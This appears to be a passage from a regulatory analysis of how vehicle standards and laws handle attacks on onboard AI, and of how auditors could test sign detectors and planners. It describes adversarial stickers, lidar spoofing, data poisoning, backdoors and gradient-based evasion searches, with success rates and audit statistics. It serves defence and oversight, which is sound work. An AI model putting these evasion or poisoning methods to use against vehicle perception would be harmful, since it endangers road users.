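The manufacturer must consider every listed threat, and the examiner can ask for the reasons behind a low rating. If the manufacturer omits an unlisted threat, the file contains no rating to question, so the examiner has to know about the attack already and notice that it is missing. Adding altered signs to Part A would therefore be useful even if most manufacturers rated the risk as low.

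### Judging a result without a threshold

Suppose an examiner notices the omission, and the manufacturer responds with a test in which engineers put 30 different stickers on a stop sign, one at a time, and the car stops every time. If the stickers are a fair sample of what an attacker might try, up to about 10% of such attacks could still succeed (at the 95% confidence level). With 300 stickers and no failures, the limit would be about 1%. The regulation requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" but gives no basis for choosing between 30 stickers and 300.

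Under the interpretation document, the manufacturer can explain what it tested, why it chose the method, who did the work and what counted as a pass. But the manufacturer chooses the pass mark, so it can set one that its own car will meet.

Cryptography is easier to examine than learned components because the regulation requires manufacturers to use cryptographic modules that follow consensus standards or to justify their choice. An examiner who finds an outdated algorithm can therefore point to a standard. No comparable rule exists for learned components. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no scientific consensus in 2024 on how to measure the changes an attacker might make to an autonomous car's inputs, so an examiner couldn't simply adopt a limit from research.

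The authority still has clear grounds for refusal if the manufacturer never assessed the risk, or claimed that a mitigation worked without testing it. A weak test is harder to reject, because "sufficient" is a matter of judgement and the manufacturer can defend its own criteria. In practice, the regulation gives examiners much more power to demand that a manufacturer study altered signs than to demand a particular level of resistance to them.

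An approval authority could reduce this uncertainty without waiting for an amendment. It already has to set minimum performance levels and share them with other authorities, and it could include one for altered signs. If another authority objected and the two couldn't agree, the responsible UN working party would have to agree on a common interpretation, which all authorities would then have to apply. Reaching a common interpretation would take longer than setting a national rule, but it would stop manufacturers from looking for the most lenient national rule.

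There are also reasons to be cautious about adding a new entry. The dispute over satellite signals arose because UNECE paired a real threat with a mitigation that manufacturers can't yet implement. If the new entry required tests with a fixed set of stickers, engineers might train their detectors to resist only those stickers. The entry would work better if its mitigation described the required result, such as stopping at an altered sign, and left the method open.

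### UN work on the list in 2026

The UN's informal group on cyber security and software updates spent much of 2026 on other matters, including modified vehicles, separate approval of components and the identification of software versions. GlobalAutoRegs lists its documents from the first half of the year, and GlobalAutoRegs those from June to November. No title or summary in either list contains a proposal on attacks against AI. (One document does amend "para. AI", but those are just the paragraph's letters.)

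The group did consider changing Annex 5 for another reason. In April, the United Kingdom proposed new entries on the companies that operate automated vehicles. Because these companies are the manufacturer's customers, the rules on supplier risk don't cover them. In its presentation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom warned that an operator under cyberattack could send a vehicle unauthorised requests. By the summer meeting, the group had concluded that the proposal needed further work.

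The group didn't discuss the proposal on 3 September, but in its minutes it invited participants to consider "a general refresh of Annex 5" (GlobalAutoRegs, *CS/OTA Task Force*, 2026). That refresh is the most obvious opportunity to add evasion attacks and training data, though neither appears in the minutes. Later that month, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted an amended version of the disputed proposal that one authority should issue both the CSMS certificate and the type approval. It also adopted guidance on modified vehicles for the interpretation document. Both go to the World Forum in March 2027.

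A separate UN group is working on AI in vehicles. The World Forum created it in March 2025 after a proposal from the United Kingdom and Germany, and its tasks included a literature review and guidance on best practices. The group's draft reference document of May 2026 lists data poisoning and lack of robustness among the risks of AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For each risk, the draft gives examples of how manufacturers, suppliers and authorities might manage it.

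This draft covers the attacks in question much more closely than Annex 5 does, but it is guidance and doesn't amend Regulation No. 155. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the World Forum has extended the AI group's mandate by a year so that the group can submit a formal document in June 2027. The cybersecurity group's draft terms of reference, which run until November 2029, include support for the cybersecurity provisions of a new global regulation on automated driving, but no specific task on AI. Unless someone brings the AI group's findings into the review of Annex 5, examiners could still have a UN threat list that omits data poisoning, even after UN guidance names it.

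## What other standards and laws require for onboard AI

The UN threat list has no entry for altered signs, so an examiner might look for a requirement elsewhere. Carmakers also follow safety standards for electronics and AI, the UN adopted rules for automated driving in June 2026, and the EU's AI Act mentions both poisoning and adversarial examples. None of the documents below does all four things needed to settle the matter: name the manipulation of learned components, require a test against it, set a pass mark and bind the manufacturer.

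### One missed pedestrian, three possible causes

Suppose an automated vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian at night because its detector missed her. Which standard applies depends on the cause. If a faulty memory chip corrupted the camera image, the cause is a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers as functional safety. If everything worked as designed but the detector had been trained on too few images of people in dark raincoats, the cause is a performance limit, which ISO 21448 covers as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). If the raincoat carried a pattern designed to hide its wearer from detectors, the cause is deliberate manipulation, which the car industry handles as cybersecurity under ISO/SAE 21434.

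Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity (S0 to S3), by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (E0 to E4), and by how well people could still avoid that harm (C0 to C3). A missed pedestrian in city traffic, with no driver to step in, would probably get the highest value for all three. Those ratings put it at ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four integrity levels, which has a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. This kind of target makes sense for chips, because engineers can measure how often they fail, but it doesn't suit attacks on the AI, such as someone wearing a raincoat designed to fool it, because nobody can measure how often those will happen.

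To address performance limits, engineers look for conditions that trigger errors, such as dark clothing in rain, and use test drives to estimate how many such conditions remain unknown. If a fleet drives T hours without missing a pedestrian, the true miss rate is below about 3/T per hour at the 95% confidence level. Three million hours without a miss therefore support a claim of less than one miss per million hours. But this assumes that conditions on the road will resemble those in the test. An attacker can break that assumption by creating a pattern that never appeared in the test and displaying it every evening at the same crossing.

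ISO 21448 sensibly excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, and ISO 26262 requires only that companies keep their safety and cybersecurity teams in contact. This division works badly when the cause of a failure is unknown. An investigator may establish that the detector missed a pedestrian in a patterned raincoat without finding out whether the pattern was designed to fool it, and each team could then leave the case to the other.

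### Safety standards for onboard AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this safety work to AI in production vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by hardware errors, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies". An output insufficiency is, roughly, an inadequate output from a model that has no fault, such as the missed dark raincoat. It also covers the whole life of an AI system, from safety requirements and training data to testing, monitoring on the road and re-approval after retraining. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, applies the document to a learned object detector.

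The scope and clause headings of ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention attackers. A manufacturer could still apply it to an altered road sign, arguing that the AI's output is inadequate whatever the cause. The clauses on datasets might also help against data poisoning, since a company that analyses and verifies its training data is more likely to notice a strange batch of labels. But the document is voluntary, and its clause on designing thresholds leaves the manufacturer to set the thresholds for passing.

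ISO listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, according to Serbia's standards catalogue. The revision would be a good opportunity to cover deliberate manipulation of AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report on functional safety and AI, already has a clause on adversarial machine learning, as does a version of the report from BIS, the Indian standards body.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, is an American standard for building and evaluating a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. It contains long lists of prompts that remind developers what the argument should address. It does not cover information security in detail, but it includes a general requirement for a Security Plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. It does cover foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. The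 scope as reproduced by GlobalSpec, an engineering catalogue, also includes misleading sensor data and incorrect or biased training data.

This makes UL 4600 the most useful of the vehicle safety standards for an examiner looking at attacks. A false lidar echo is misleading sensor data and a mislabelled image is incorrect training data, whether or not anyone meant harm, so an assessor could fairly reject a safety case that ignored them. But UL 4600 sets no minimum level of driving performance, and a developer might try to satisfy the Security Plan requirement with a plan that covers only networks and cryptographic keys.

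ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems and, according to the scope that BSI publishes, "outlines cybersecurity considerations". The November 2024 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), has an annex of about 20 pages on AI safety, but the annex is "informative", meaning it contains no requirements. The document also exempts systems that were in operation or under development before it was published. A robotaxi company could therefore leave out the cars it already has on the road, although nothing suggests that their detectors are harder to fool.

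### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), published by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security testing, describes them as having the same technical requirements but different legal routes. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that grant type approval and recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

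Regulation No. 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. The earliest it can enter into force is therefore the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an entry-into-force date roughly a month after the June vote, which conflicts with this notice.

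The World Forum's vote established the global technical regulation but did not make it national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that decides it can't do so sends the World Forum a written explanation.

#### An audited organisation and a safety case

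Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to run a safety management system for the whole life of the automated driving system. This resembles the CSMS under Regulation No. 155, but covers safety instead of cybersecurity. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January 2026 draft, adds that the safety management system includes periodic independent audits, internal and external.

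The manufacturer must also present a safety case to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It supports the case with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, and the authority may demand further tests. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports safety problems.

The requirements for driving are general. For example, the draft that Sidley analysed required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

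AUTOCRYPT describes the rules as recognising a cybersecurity responsibility that lasts for the vehicle's whole life, consistent with Regulation No. 155. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to change what the accompanying guidance says manufacturers should report. The proposal would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant ECU, and delete "ADS control channel manipulated". The new wording would cover threats that haven't yet succeeded. But it still describes the problem as a threat to an ECU, so a manufacturer might not think to report a stop sign that its cars misread.

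#### A competent human driver as the benchmark

According to UN News, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This may be the most useful requirement for AI security, although it doesn't mention security. A competent driver stops at a stop sign with a small sticker on it, and brakes for a pedestrian whom a laser has hidden from a lidar. An examiner could therefore treat a system's failure to do either as bad driving, without first deciding whether a sticker is a cyber threat.

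The manufacturer could reply that the benchmark compares overall safety, so a fleet that crashes much less often than human drivers could fail at one doctored sign and still be safer. Without a numerical limit, the authority would have to judge how much a rare but repeatable failure matters. The manufacturer could also reply that the benchmark covers only "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries, as AUTOCRYPT puts it, and that sabotage is not foreseeable. This is unconvincing for altered signs, because researchers have publicly demonstrated attacks that use them since 2018.

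Examiners may also have no prescribed way to check some requirements. In a September 2026 paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements without specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions without corresponding requirements. It asked whether the assessment section should be aligned with the requirements, simplified or removed.

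#### What might change by 2029

In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. It was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a system reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The summary doesn't mention attacks, but all three problems would also make it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary error. A requirement to keep intermediate outputs, for instance, would help security examiners as well as accident investigators.

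The UN group on automated driving has a mandate to amend both sets of rules in at least two rounds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, intermediate drafts are due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, so a requirement on end-to-end models may be years away.

Until then, authorities can consult a general document on AI that the World Forum adopted in June 2024. It recommends that developers consider safety and security when they implement AI and validate AI systems before deployment. The World Forum first discussed it as a draft resolution, but the drafters changed "resolution" to "guidance document" in January 2024 because the text was not mature enough (GlobalAutoRegs, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024).

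### How the EU AI Act treats vehicles

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the relevant attacks more clearly than any of the UN texts. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These categories cover altered road signs, backdoors introduced by suppliers and model theft. The article doesn't specify how many altered signs a system must withstand.

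Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, however. Under Article 2, most of the Act doesn't apply to AI in products covered by certain older laws, including those on vehicle type approval. Instead, Article 109 amends the EU's vehicle safety regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. A pedestrian detector is a safety component, but its manufacturer has no new duty until the Commission writes such a rule.

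It seems odd that a company selling software for ranking job applicants will have to meet Article 15 directly, while the maker of a detector that decides whether a car brakes will not. They are treated differently because vehicles already need approval from an authority, and EU lawmakers didn't want two overlapping procedures. This is defensible if vehicle law eventually includes equivalent requirements. The phrase "take into account" is a weak guarantee of that, since the Commission could consider Article 15 and decide that existing cybersecurity rules are enough.

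The European Union has its own type-approval rules for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. They require a safety management system and documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. But the Commission first adopted them in 2022, two years before the AI Act created the duty to consider its Article 15. The next substantial revision would be the natural place to address poisoning and adversarial examples.

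In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The proposal matters less for cars than for other products, because Article 15 would not apply directly to cars on either date. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets general security requirements for digital products, also leaves vehicles to vehicle law.

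### General standards for AI security

Standards bodies outside the car industry have written about attacks on AI. ISO/IEC 27090, which circulated as a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. An auditor could use it as a list of attacks to ask about, but couldn't fail a manufacturer for ignoring it, because it is only guidance.

EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets security requirements for developers and operators of AI systems, from design to the end of a system's life. It grew out of a specification ETSI published in 2025. The requirements include considering attacks such as data poisoning, recording where data came from, and testing a model's security before release. A carmaker could write these requirements into its contract with the supplier of a detector, and then audit the supplier against them.

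But neither document is specific to vehicles. A tester who followed the ETSI standard could attack a sign detector thoroughly on a computer without finding out whether the car keeps the sign in memory, compares it with a map or stops in time. Compliance is also voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

### China

China's national standard GB 44495-2024 makes vehicle cybersecurity compulsory. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and types approved earlier have until 1 January 2028 to comply. It requires a management system and a risk assessment, as UN Regulation No. 155 does, and adds technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data.

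This gives Chinese testers a firmer basis than their European colleagues have for rejecting a badly protected network. A manufacturer also can't choose a convenient test for its own update system when the standard already describes a test. The comparison shows that fixed tests are possible for vehicle cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that they are possible for AI, because none of those four areas concerns how a learned component responds to an altered scene.

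China is also preparing a national regulation for automated driving. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the draft global technical regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If some of the additions are tests with fixed conditions, they could provide what the UN text lacks, but nothing in the session report suggests that they cover attacks on AI.

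### The United States

NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) is the American document that addresses these attacks most directly. It recommends that manufacturers consider false satellite signals, altered road signs, the jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, the blinding of cameras, and inputs that cause false positives in machine learning. This covers most of what the UN threat list omits, but not poisoning. Compliance is voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignored the recommendation would find it hard to claim later that it had not been warned.

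NHTSA is updating its separate guidance on automated driving. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026 and listed 15 potential chapters, including ones on safety management systems, safety cases and testing. None is on cybersecurity, although a chapter on verification and validation could still cover attacks.

No federal motor vehicle safety standard covers cybersecurity, and one for learned components would be hard to write. Sidley notes that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. A general duty to avoid unreasonable risk would not qualify, so NHTSA would first need an agreed test with a pass mark. Researchers haven't been able to provide such a test for altered signs. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

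Manufacturers still cannot ignore the problem, because a security weakness can count as a safety defect. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after Miller and Valasek's demonstration in 2015. The same reasoning could apply to a detector that a cheap sticker can fool. But defect law works only after a car is on sale and someone has discovered the weakness.

Starting with model year 2027, a binding US Commerce Department rule prohibits automated driving software from companies with certain links to China or Russia. This may reduce the risk that a hostile government will put a backdoor in a model. However, the rule doesn't require anyone to examine the model, so it wouldn't prohibit a detector trained on poisoned labels from a US contractor.

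Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. More authority would make it easier for NHTSA to demand evidence about attacks, but it would still have to decide what evidence is enough.

### Should AI security be part of the safety case?

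Regulation No. 185 will require a safety case, and manufacturers could use it to address attacks on learned components. If the case claims that the car brakes for pedestrians in time, a poster that prevents this makes the claim false, whether or not anyone meant it as an attack. Many remedies, such as a second type of sensor or a lower speed near crossings, help against both errors and attacks. Covering both in a single argument also makes it less likely that the safety and security teams will each assume the other has dealt with a problem.

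Safety engineers could wrongly treat attacks as one more rare event. If a camera and a lidar each independently miss one pedestrian in 1,000, the car misses one in a million, which may look good enough. But if an attacker hides a pedestrian from the camera, the car has only the lidar, and a miss is a thousand times more likely. Multiplying this by a small probability of attack would make the risk look negligible, but that probability depends on what the attacker wants and may rise sharply once a method becomes public.

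In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to complement those for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, validation, changes to the model and monitoring in operation. A separate audit would put specialists in charge of checking these areas. They could ask who labelled the images and who could alter them, which a safety case focused on the finished car might leave out.

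The Dutch proposal, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, would regulate AI through organisational processes instead of technical requirements, which would avoid the need for product-specific tests. This is attractive for manufacturers that update their models often, but it repeats the main weakness of CSMS audits, which show little about the product itself. A fourth management system would also add paperwork and create another boundary between teams where they can lose track of a problem.

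Examining suppliers separately is easier to defend. The United Kingdom and the VCA are considering whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from any particular vehicle. Independent auditors could then examine the company that built the model without repeating the audit for every car that uses it. In their October paper, the United Kingdom and the VCA warned that the requirements are difficult to split, that companies might withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

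The final judgement is better made in the safety case, because whether an attack is dangerous depends on the whole vehicle. The stop-sign experiments described earlier showed that an attack can defeat a detector most of the time without changing where the car stops, which an audit of the AI alone would miss. But to support a claim that the detector is robust, the safety case needs evidence from people who have tried to defeat the model and from auditors who have traced its training data.

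### The four questions for each document

The answers below concern only the manipulation of learned components. Several of these documents demand other tests or set thresholds for other problems.

| Document | Names such manipulation? | Demands a test against it? | Sets a pass mark? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No | No | No | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | No, excludes cybersecurity threats | No | No | Voluntary |
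| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not in its scope | General AI testing | Left to the manufacturer | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Partly: misleading sensor data, physical attacks | Evidence, but no fixed test | No | Voluntary |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Outlines cybersecurity in general | No fixed test | No | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Cybersecurity in general | General driving tests | No number; human driver as benchmark | From late January 2027, unless too many countries object |
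| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Cybersecurity in general | General driving tests | No number; human driver as benchmark | Only through national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Measures "where appropriate" | No | Not directly for vehicles |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Yes | No, guidance only | No | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Yes | Security testing before release | No | Voluntary |
| GB 44495-2024 | No | Only for networks, updates and data | No | Yes, in China |
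| NHTSA best practices (2022) | Yes, except poisoning | No | No | Voluntary |
| US Commerce Department rule | No, restricts the supplier's origin | No | No | Yes, in the United States |

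## How a learned component could be audited

None of the standards and laws described so far specifies how an examiner should attack a car's sign detector and how well the detector must withstand the attack. In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, a group from the JRC, several universities and other institutes, proposed a way to do this. The work began with an online workshop of 21 academics. A smaller group of experts then studied each topic in more depth.

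They use the word "audit" more broadly than ISO does, because their auditor would also attack the model and measure the result.

### Three criteria

The proposed auditor validates the model's design, tests its robustness within the system, and tests whether its defences work within the system.

To validate the design, the auditor looks at how the developers used their data, which methods and defences they chose, and why. If a defence comes with a mathematical guarantee, the auditor checks that the guarantee fits the application. For example, even a correct proof that faint noise can't change a sign detector's output is little help against stickers on the sign.

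The other two criteria require experiments. To test robustness, the auditor attacks the model and counts the errors. The words "within the system" matter because a car may also have a map, a memory for signs or a second sensor that corrects the model.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues include tests of defences against evasion mainly for completeness, in case such attacks become more common. This seems too relaxed, because they also note that many published defences stop only particular attacks and give a false sense of security. If a manufacturer rates altered signs as a low risk because it has installed a filter for stickers, the rating depends on the filter, so the auditor should attack the filter too.

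An audit would check every production model for backdoors, and for leaks wherever users' privacy is at stake. Crude poisoning lowers a model's ordinary accuracy, so measuring that accuracy is also an indirect test for poisoning.

### A claim that a test can contradict

An auditor can't test the statement "our sign detector is robust". *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robustness claim has to specify the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. The paper distinguishes testing, which produces observations, from auditing, which assesses whether all the evidence is good enough to support the claim.

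A manufacturer might claim, for example, that for any printed sticker covering at most a tenth of a stop sign, its car stops in at least 99% of approaches in daylight at up to 50 km/h. The auditor can look for a sticker that makes the claim false, but must first decide how much access to have, which changes to permit, what wrong answer to aim for and how long to search.

### Access to the model

A real attacker probably has only black-box access, because manufacturers keep their models secret. Fernández Llorca and colleagues would still give the auditor white-box access to study the worst case. The auditor then doesn't have to assume the model will stay secret for the life of the car.

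White-box attacks can also give misleading results. Most of them follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the model's error fastest. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the weakness, so a standard attack fails and the model looks safe. The auditor has to adapt the attack to the model, and should also try black-box attacks.

Owotogbe and colleagues describe a further kind of access, "outside-the-box" access, to code, documentation, data and the developer's internal test results. An auditor investigating poisoning needs this access most, because the parameters don't record who labelled the training images.

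### Permitted changes

The auditor must also decide what an attacker may do to the input. Researchers usually express this as a limit on a norm, such as the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any pixel value. The L0 norm instead counts the changed pixels, however much each one changes, so it is better suited to attacks like graffiti.

If the sign fills 10,000 pixels of the camera image, a sticker covering a tenth of it corresponds to an L0 limit of 1,000 pixels. But that limit would also permit 1,000 separate dots scattered over the sign, which could not be printed as one sticker, so the auditor should also require the changed pixels to form a connected patch. Neither norm suits lidar, for which Fernández Llorca and colleagues suggest measures based on adding a consistent object to the scene.

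The result of an audit can depend on which attacks the auditor permits. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested attacks on end-to-end planners that generate several trajectories and score them. With a simulated physical patch on one recorded drive, a planner hardened by training on varied images held up best, and its score fell by 10.2%. The same planner remained highly vulnerable to digital changes to its input, so it might pass an audit that permitted only patches but would fail one that permitted digital changes.

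The patch is the relevant test of the stop-sign claim. Digital attacks are still useful because they reveal a weakness in the model that somebody may later learn to exploit with a printed pattern. Patches can also be dangerous: across all the drives in the same study, they raised the rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for another planner, DiffusionDrive.

### Targeted attacks and computing time

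An untargeted attack on a stop sign succeeds if the model mistakes the sign for anything else, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "yield". Targeted attacks are harder and transfer less well to unfamiliar models, but they can do more harm and reveal more about the model, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues want audits to include both.

Targeted attacks also take longer. If a sign classifier has 43 classes, each image has 42 possible wrong answers. Trying all of them on 2,000 test images, with 100 steps per attack, takes 8.4 million steps. That is a little over two hours at 1,000 steps a second, but 97 days for a large driving model that needs a second per step. An Italian technical service, which has only a few days to examine and test a vehicle, would have to run these attacks beforehand or test far fewer images.

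A complete search for weaknesses is possible in principle but not practical. Fernández Llorca and colleagues therefore ask auditors to balance running time against the chance of finding a weakness, and to document what they chose. Without that record, a reader can't tell how long an unsuccessful attack ran.

### Benign and adversarial accuracy

Benign accuracy is the share of correct answers when nobody attacks the model, and adversarial accuracy is the share under attack. Suppose a classifier reads 960 of 1,000 sign images correctly, but only 700 after the auditor attacks them. Its benign accuracy is 96% and its adversarial accuracy is 70%. The attack turned 260 of the 960 correct answers into errors, a success rate of 27%. The model would have made the other 40 errors without the attack, which can't be seen from the adversarial accuracy alone.

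The result also depends on how the auditor combines several attacks. If a second attack leaves 700 correct answers but defeats a different 260 images, the average accuracy is still 70%. But an attacker can choose whichever method works on a given sign. The component classifies only 440 images correctly under both attacks, so its adversarial accuracy against that attacker is 44%.

A sign detector has to find signs as well as read them, so measuring its accuracy on single signs misses some failures. In a digital experiment, Dede and colleagues made a detector report more than 100 signs in a scene that contained two. An audit that checked only whether the detector still found the two real signs could miss this, so the auditor should also count detections of objects that don't exist.

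### Checking that the attack works

If an auditor's attack rarely succeeds, the model may be robust or the attack may be faulty. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend two sanity checks for evasion attacks. Allowing larger changes to the input should raise the success rate, and very large changes should reduce the model's accuracy to that of random guessing.

Suppose a model has 60% accuracy under an attack that may change each pixel value by up to 8, and 75% under one that may change it by up to 16. Any change permitted under the smaller limit is also permitted under the larger one, so the second attack should lower accuracy at least as much as the first. The auditor should look for a mistake in the attack before concluding that the model is robust. With no limit, the attack could turn every image plain grey, and a classifier with 43 equally common classes would then be right about 2.3%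 of the time (1/43). If the classifier still gets half the images right, something is wrong with the attack.

These checks can expose a broken attack but can't prove that a working one is the best available. No comparable guidelines existed for backdoor scans or privacy tests in 2024. For backdoors, Fernández Llorca and colleagues suggest running several detection methods based on different assumptions, since a trigger that evades one may not evade another.

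The audit report should contain:

- the attacks chosen, the reasons for them, their settings and the norms;
- the benign accuracy and the accuracy under each attack, or the equivalent results for backdoors and privacy;
- the results of the sanity checks;
- the parts of the vehicle that took part in the test.

This is a sensible minimum. For the stop-sign claim, the report should also list each failed approach with its distance, speed and weather, so that engineers can see whether failures cluster.

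### A trial audit of a sign classifier

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI, but unrelated to the British standards body) tried a similar idea with the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, presented in 2023 by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes 50 requirements for AI in vehicles, each graded by the four integrity levels of ISO 26262. The researchers applied three of the requirements to a classifier they had trained on 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

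| Requirement | Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy above 90% in simulated heavy rain | About 79% on 2,580 images | Fail |
| Same requirement, tested with an attack | Accuracy above 90% under a digital evasion attack | About 21% | Fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of documents, code and data | Three separate datasets | Pass |
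| The model's decisions are explained | Heat maps for 60 images per class | Decisions based mainly on the centre of the image | Pass |

The trial is useful because the team set a pass mark in advance and judged the classifier against it. The classifier fell below the 90% mark, but that figure was only an example, and Alagarswamy and colleagues say that domain experts would have to justify the figure for a real car. They tested the classifier without a detector, a tracker or a vehicle, and they consider physical attacks a larger threat than the digital one they used.

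The classifier met the requirement on explanations even though the attack succeeded. A heat map can confirm that a model's output depends on the sign and not on the trees behind it, but an attacker can put the sticker on the sign. Auditors should therefore treat a good explanation as evidence about the model's design, not its resistance to attack.

The 21% also shows why a report must name the norm. Alagarswamy and colleagues give the permitted change as 0.3 but don't name the norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each could change by up to 0.3, the permitted change was almost ten times the usual 8 out of 255. An unprotected model should then get almost nothing right, so 21% would suggest that the attack was not working at full strength. If 0.3 was instead the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, the attacker could not turn a single pixel from black to white, and 21% would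 be an alarming result.

The team chose a sign classifier partly because it was simple to test. It excluded behaviour prediction because it rated attacks on prediction models "unrealistic", although other researchers had shown in 2022 that a car's path could mislead such models. An auditor who relied on that rating would leave the vehicle's entire prediction layer out of the audit.

BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the project as a first step towards a Technical Guideline. According to the trade publication B2B Cyber Security, a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to develop concrete test criteria. The consultancy ADVISORI reports in *Digital attack surfaces in the car* that AIMobilityAudit produced a process for deriving and evaluating such criteria. The process is useful, but an examiner would still have to use it to derive the pass mark.

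### What 300 successful trials can show

Suppose an auditor puts a different sticker on a stop sign for each of 300 approaches, and the car stops every time. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 approaches without a failure. At five minutes each, these would take 250 hours instead of 25.

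Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the auditor used only ten stickers and drove past each 30 times, the 300 results might depend almost entirely on the ten designs. In the extreme case, where each sticker either always works or never does, the auditor has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

Even 300 independent trials support a claim only about stickers sampled the same way as the test stickers. Suppose 50 of 10,000 possible designs defeat the car. A random sticker then has a 0.5% chance of working, and the car has about a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials. An attacker who tries random designs on a copy of the model needs about 200 attempts on average to find one that works, and using the model's gradients could shorten the search considerably. The attacker can then print that design and use it every time, which raises the failure rate at that junction to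 100% even though the auditor's claim about random stickers is still true.

The manufacturer in the example claimed that its car stops for *any* permitted sticker, so a random sample can't establish the claim. Searching for the worst sticker is a better test. If two specialists with white-box access search for four weeks and find nothing, the result has no confidence level, but it is better evidence of how the car would handle a determined attacker than a test of 300 random stickers. An audit should include both, because random trials estimate how well the car handles ordinary stickers and damage, while the search tests the claim about attacks.

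### Parts first or the whole vehicle first

Fernández Llorca and colleagues found little research on auditing a system with several AI components. Auditors could test each model alone, then combine the models step by step and test again, as in ISO 26262's approach to software. Alternatively, they could test the whole system first and examine individual components only if it fails.

Testing the whole vehicle first keeps auditors from spending time on weaknesses that never affect its motion. The earlier stop-sign experiments support this approach, because an attack that succeeded against the component more than 70% of the time never made the car cross the line. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses the same result to argue for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

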